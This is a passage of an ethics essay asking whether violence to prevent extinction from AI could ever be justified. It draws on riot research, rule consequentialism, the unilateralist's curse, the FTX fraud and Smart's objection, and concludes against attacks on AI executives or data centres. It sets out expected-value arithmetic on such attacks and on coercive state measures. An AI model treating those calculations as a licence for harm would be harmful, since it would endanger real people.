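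Studies of real riots have found different political effects. Omar Wasow, a political scientist, used rainfall to study the violent protests that followed Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968. Rain keeps people indoors for reasons unrelated to politics, so comparing wet and dry places can show the protests' effect. He estimated that the protests moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans in that year's presidential election. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found that voters near the 1992 Los Angeles riot became more willing to fund public schools, which suggests that a riot can sometimes win support for its participants.

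A reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* who had reviewed this research was 90 per cent confident that peaceful protest works and 80 per cent confident that violent protest does not, but only 40 per cent confident that violence backfires. Another reader replied that the studies are biased, because successful violent movements intimidate people into not calling them violent and because few academics would want to publish a paper in favour of violence. These are reasonable doubts about the size of the effects, but they are not evidence that violence works. Firebombing a house at night is also less like anything in these studies than a riot is.

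### Consequentialists who follow rules

The argument that violence fails depends on the facts of each case. Many consequentialists want a firmer basis for restraint, and they have developed several accounts of why someone who cares only about results should not decide every question by calculating the expected results.

In a 1984 paper, the American philosopher Peter Railton distinguished what makes an action right from how a person should decide what to do. He imagined Juan, who makes an extra trip to visit his wife when she is unhappy, although the fare could help to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Juan acts from love, without calculating which choice would do more good. Railton called someone like him a sophisticated consequentialist, because he would change his way of life if he came to think it did less good than the alternatives. A person who constantly calculated might be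 a worse husband and do less good overall. By the same reasoning, a sophisticated consequentialist can have a settled refusal to hurt people, and never weigh up whether to commit murder.

The British philosopher R. M. Hare described two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, we follow simple principles, such as keeping promises and not killing. At the critical level, we choose those principles by asking which ones would do the most good if people held them. Hare imagined an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no bias, who could think critically about every choice, and a "prole" who could only follow intuitions. Real people are somewhere in between, and Hare thought we should think much like the prole when we are frightened or have something to gain.

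Brad Hooker's rule consequentialism goes further and makes rules the test of right and wrong. On his view, an act is wrong if it breaks the code whose acceptance by nearly everyone in each new generation would have the best expected results. A code that let people attack anyone they believed was about to cause mass death would have permitted the murders of American abortion doctors, because their killers believed they were preventing a slaughter. A code with that permission would be worse than one without it, even if a few of the people who acted on it were right.

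Yudkowsky gave a more psychological argument in a series of 2008 blog posts, including *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He suggested that evolution has shaped people to seize power while sincerely believing they do so for everyone's good. A person who feels that a situation justifies breaking a serious moral rule should therefore distrust that feeling, because most people who thought they had found an exception were mistaken.

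Even if people are usually careful, most of those who think their case is an exception to the rule against violence could be wrong. Suppose that 100,000 people consider using violence to prevent a catastrophe, and that it would help in 100 of those cases. If all 100 recognise this and only 2 per cent of the others make a mistake, 1,998 people wrongly believe they have an exception. Fewer than one in twenty of those who believe they have one are right.

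### The unilateralist's curse

The danger grows when many people could each act alone. In a 2016 paper Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that some action would be harmful, and that each person who could take it has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it to be good. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that somebody goes ahead rises quickly:

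| People able to act alone | Chance that at least one acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

Nobody in the example is reckless or badly informed, but the decision falls to whoever makes the largest error, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a "principle of conformity", under which each person gives weight to the fact that others with similar evidence and aims have held back. The group might vote, or defer to an institution that can decide for all of them.

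The principle is less attractive when staying silent is the mistake. An engineer who alone notices a fault in a reactor should report it even if twenty colleagues have said nothing. Unlike a killing, though, the report can be checked and corrected. Every prominent group campaigning against superintelligence rejects violence, and under the principle, that is evidence a would-be attacker should consider.

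### The FTX fraud

The most costly recent case of a longtermist donor breaking ordinary moral rules was Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he founded. He had promised to give away most of his fortune, and his foundation funded work on extinction risk. FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw their deposits and found that about $8 billion was missing. Much of it had gone to his trading firm, Alameda Research. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

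Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda and pleaded guilty, testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and did not think rules against lying and stealing fitted into that view. Some months before the collapse, Bankman-Fried told the economist Tyler Cowen that he would accept a gamble with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world's value and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it, and would keep taking it. After ten rounds, the expected value would be 22 per cent higher, but the chance that anything survived would be about one in 840.

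It is hard to know how much his philosophy contributed to the crime. Plenty of people steal from customers without any theory, and after the collapse he told a Vox reporter that his talk about ethics had been largely a front. But his case fits the worry about exceptions well, since he was clever, had a good cause to use as an excuse, and was wrong about the consequences.

Leading longtermists had already warned against this kind of reasoning. Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that when the stakes are immense, people feel licensed to "do whatever it takes to succeed", and that one person acting without integrity could stain the whole cause. MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that naive calculations in favour of harmful acts are "almost never correct" in practice, and that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when it would lead to the best outcome. When FTX failed, he pointed to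 both books' warnings.

These statements rest on different grounds. Damage to the cause is a bad consequence, so a large enough benefit could outweigh it. MacAskill's second remark does not depend on the balance of consequences, but he says "plausibly," so it is unclear how firmly he holds it.

### Smart's objection

The utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that a rule justified by its results could not bind anyone who knew that breaking it would be better. In a 1956 paper, he imagined a rule that gives the best outcome in 99 cases out of 100. He argued that such a rule is a useful guide for someone who is hurried or biased, but that obeying it is superstitious "rule worship" if we have worked out the consequences impartially and know that this is the hundredth case.

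Astronomical stakes make the objection more pressing. Suppose that breaking a rule against violence would damage public trust badly enough to cause a million deaths. If there could be 10¹⁶ future people, reducing the risk of extinction by more than one in ten billion would save more lives in expectation than that. If the rule is justified only by its consequences, even a tiny reduction in risk seems enough to override it.

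The natural reply is that Smart's example assumes away the difficulty. He supposes that we *know* the calculation is right, and nobody contemplating murder to save the world is in that position. This is true but incomplete, because a one in twenty chance of being right would be plenty if success saved 10¹⁶ lives and a mistake cost only a few. The reply works only if mistakes can also make extinction more likely. Let a justified attack lower the risk of extinction by *b* and a mistaken one raise it by *h*. In the example above, with 100 people right and 1,998 wrong, attacks help overall only if

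100 × *b* > 1,998 × *h*,

or if *b* is about 20 times *h*. The number of future people drops out, since it multiplies both sides. For attacks on AI executives, *b* is close to zero if companies can replace them, while *h* includes the chance that violence discredits the campaign for a treaty. The evidence that violence backfires is weak, so the argument leans mostly on *b* being tiny.

A second reply is that people who keep promises except when the stakes are astronomical are hard to trust if they think the stakes are always astronomical. Governments would not negotiate a treaty with such people, and AI companies would not let them into their buildings. Anyone who needs other people's help to prevent a catastrophe therefore has a strong reason to be predictable, and they can only earn trust by keeping to the rule when doing so means giving something up. Smart could still ask why they should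 keep to it on the one occasion when nobody would find out. Part of the answer is that people cannot change their character for a single occasion, and that secret wrongdoing tends to come out, as it did at FTX. But a consequentialist has to admit that there could be a case where neither point applies.

Hooker avoids Smart's charge of inconsistency by denying that the rules exist to maximise the good. He defends rule consequentialism because it fits our moral convictions better than its rivals do. Yet his code includes a rule to prevent disasters, which can override the others, and extinction is the worst disaster there is. The need to teach this rule to nearly everyone limits it, because it would be terrible to teach eight billion people to break any rule if they think doing so will prevent extinction.

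These replies give a consequentialist strong practical reasons never to plan a killing, but they don't prove that a killing could never be right. People who believe in side constraints can reject an attack without weighing its consequences, because trying to burn someone in their home wrongs that person whatever the attacker hopes to achieve. The attack would not avert the catastrophe, so even people who think constraints give way when enough is at stake could not justify it.

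### Why states are a different case

Most of these reasons are weaker when a government does the coercing. The United States and China together might be able to stop AI development, which a lone attacker cannot do. A legislature can hold hearings, publish its evidence and repeal a mistaken law. Voting also reduces the unilateralist's curse. If 20 people each have an independent 5 per cent chance of making the same mistake, the chance that at least one of them acts on it is 64 per cent, but the chance that a majority votes for it is less than one in a billion.

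Real legislators do not err independently, because they read the same forecasts and fear the same voters. The governments that adopted compulsory population control had advisers, ministries and foreign approval. The unilateralist's curse also applies to states that act alone. If ten countries could each bomb a foreign data centre, and each independently had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it necessary, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be about 40 per cent. That counts against Bostrom's suggestion that one superpower might impose a solution on everyone else, and in favour of requiring several states to agree.

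Yudkowsky's test of predictable, avoidable force rules out some of what states might do. A scientist whom police detain because of what someone else may do with their research could not have avoided detention by obeying the rules. The guards at a bombed data centre may be in the same position. But Bostrom's worldwide surveillance system would pass the test, because anyone who wore the tag and followed the instructions could expect to avoid arrest. So would a law confining everyone on Earth to their homes for a year, if the government announced it clearly and punished only people who went out.
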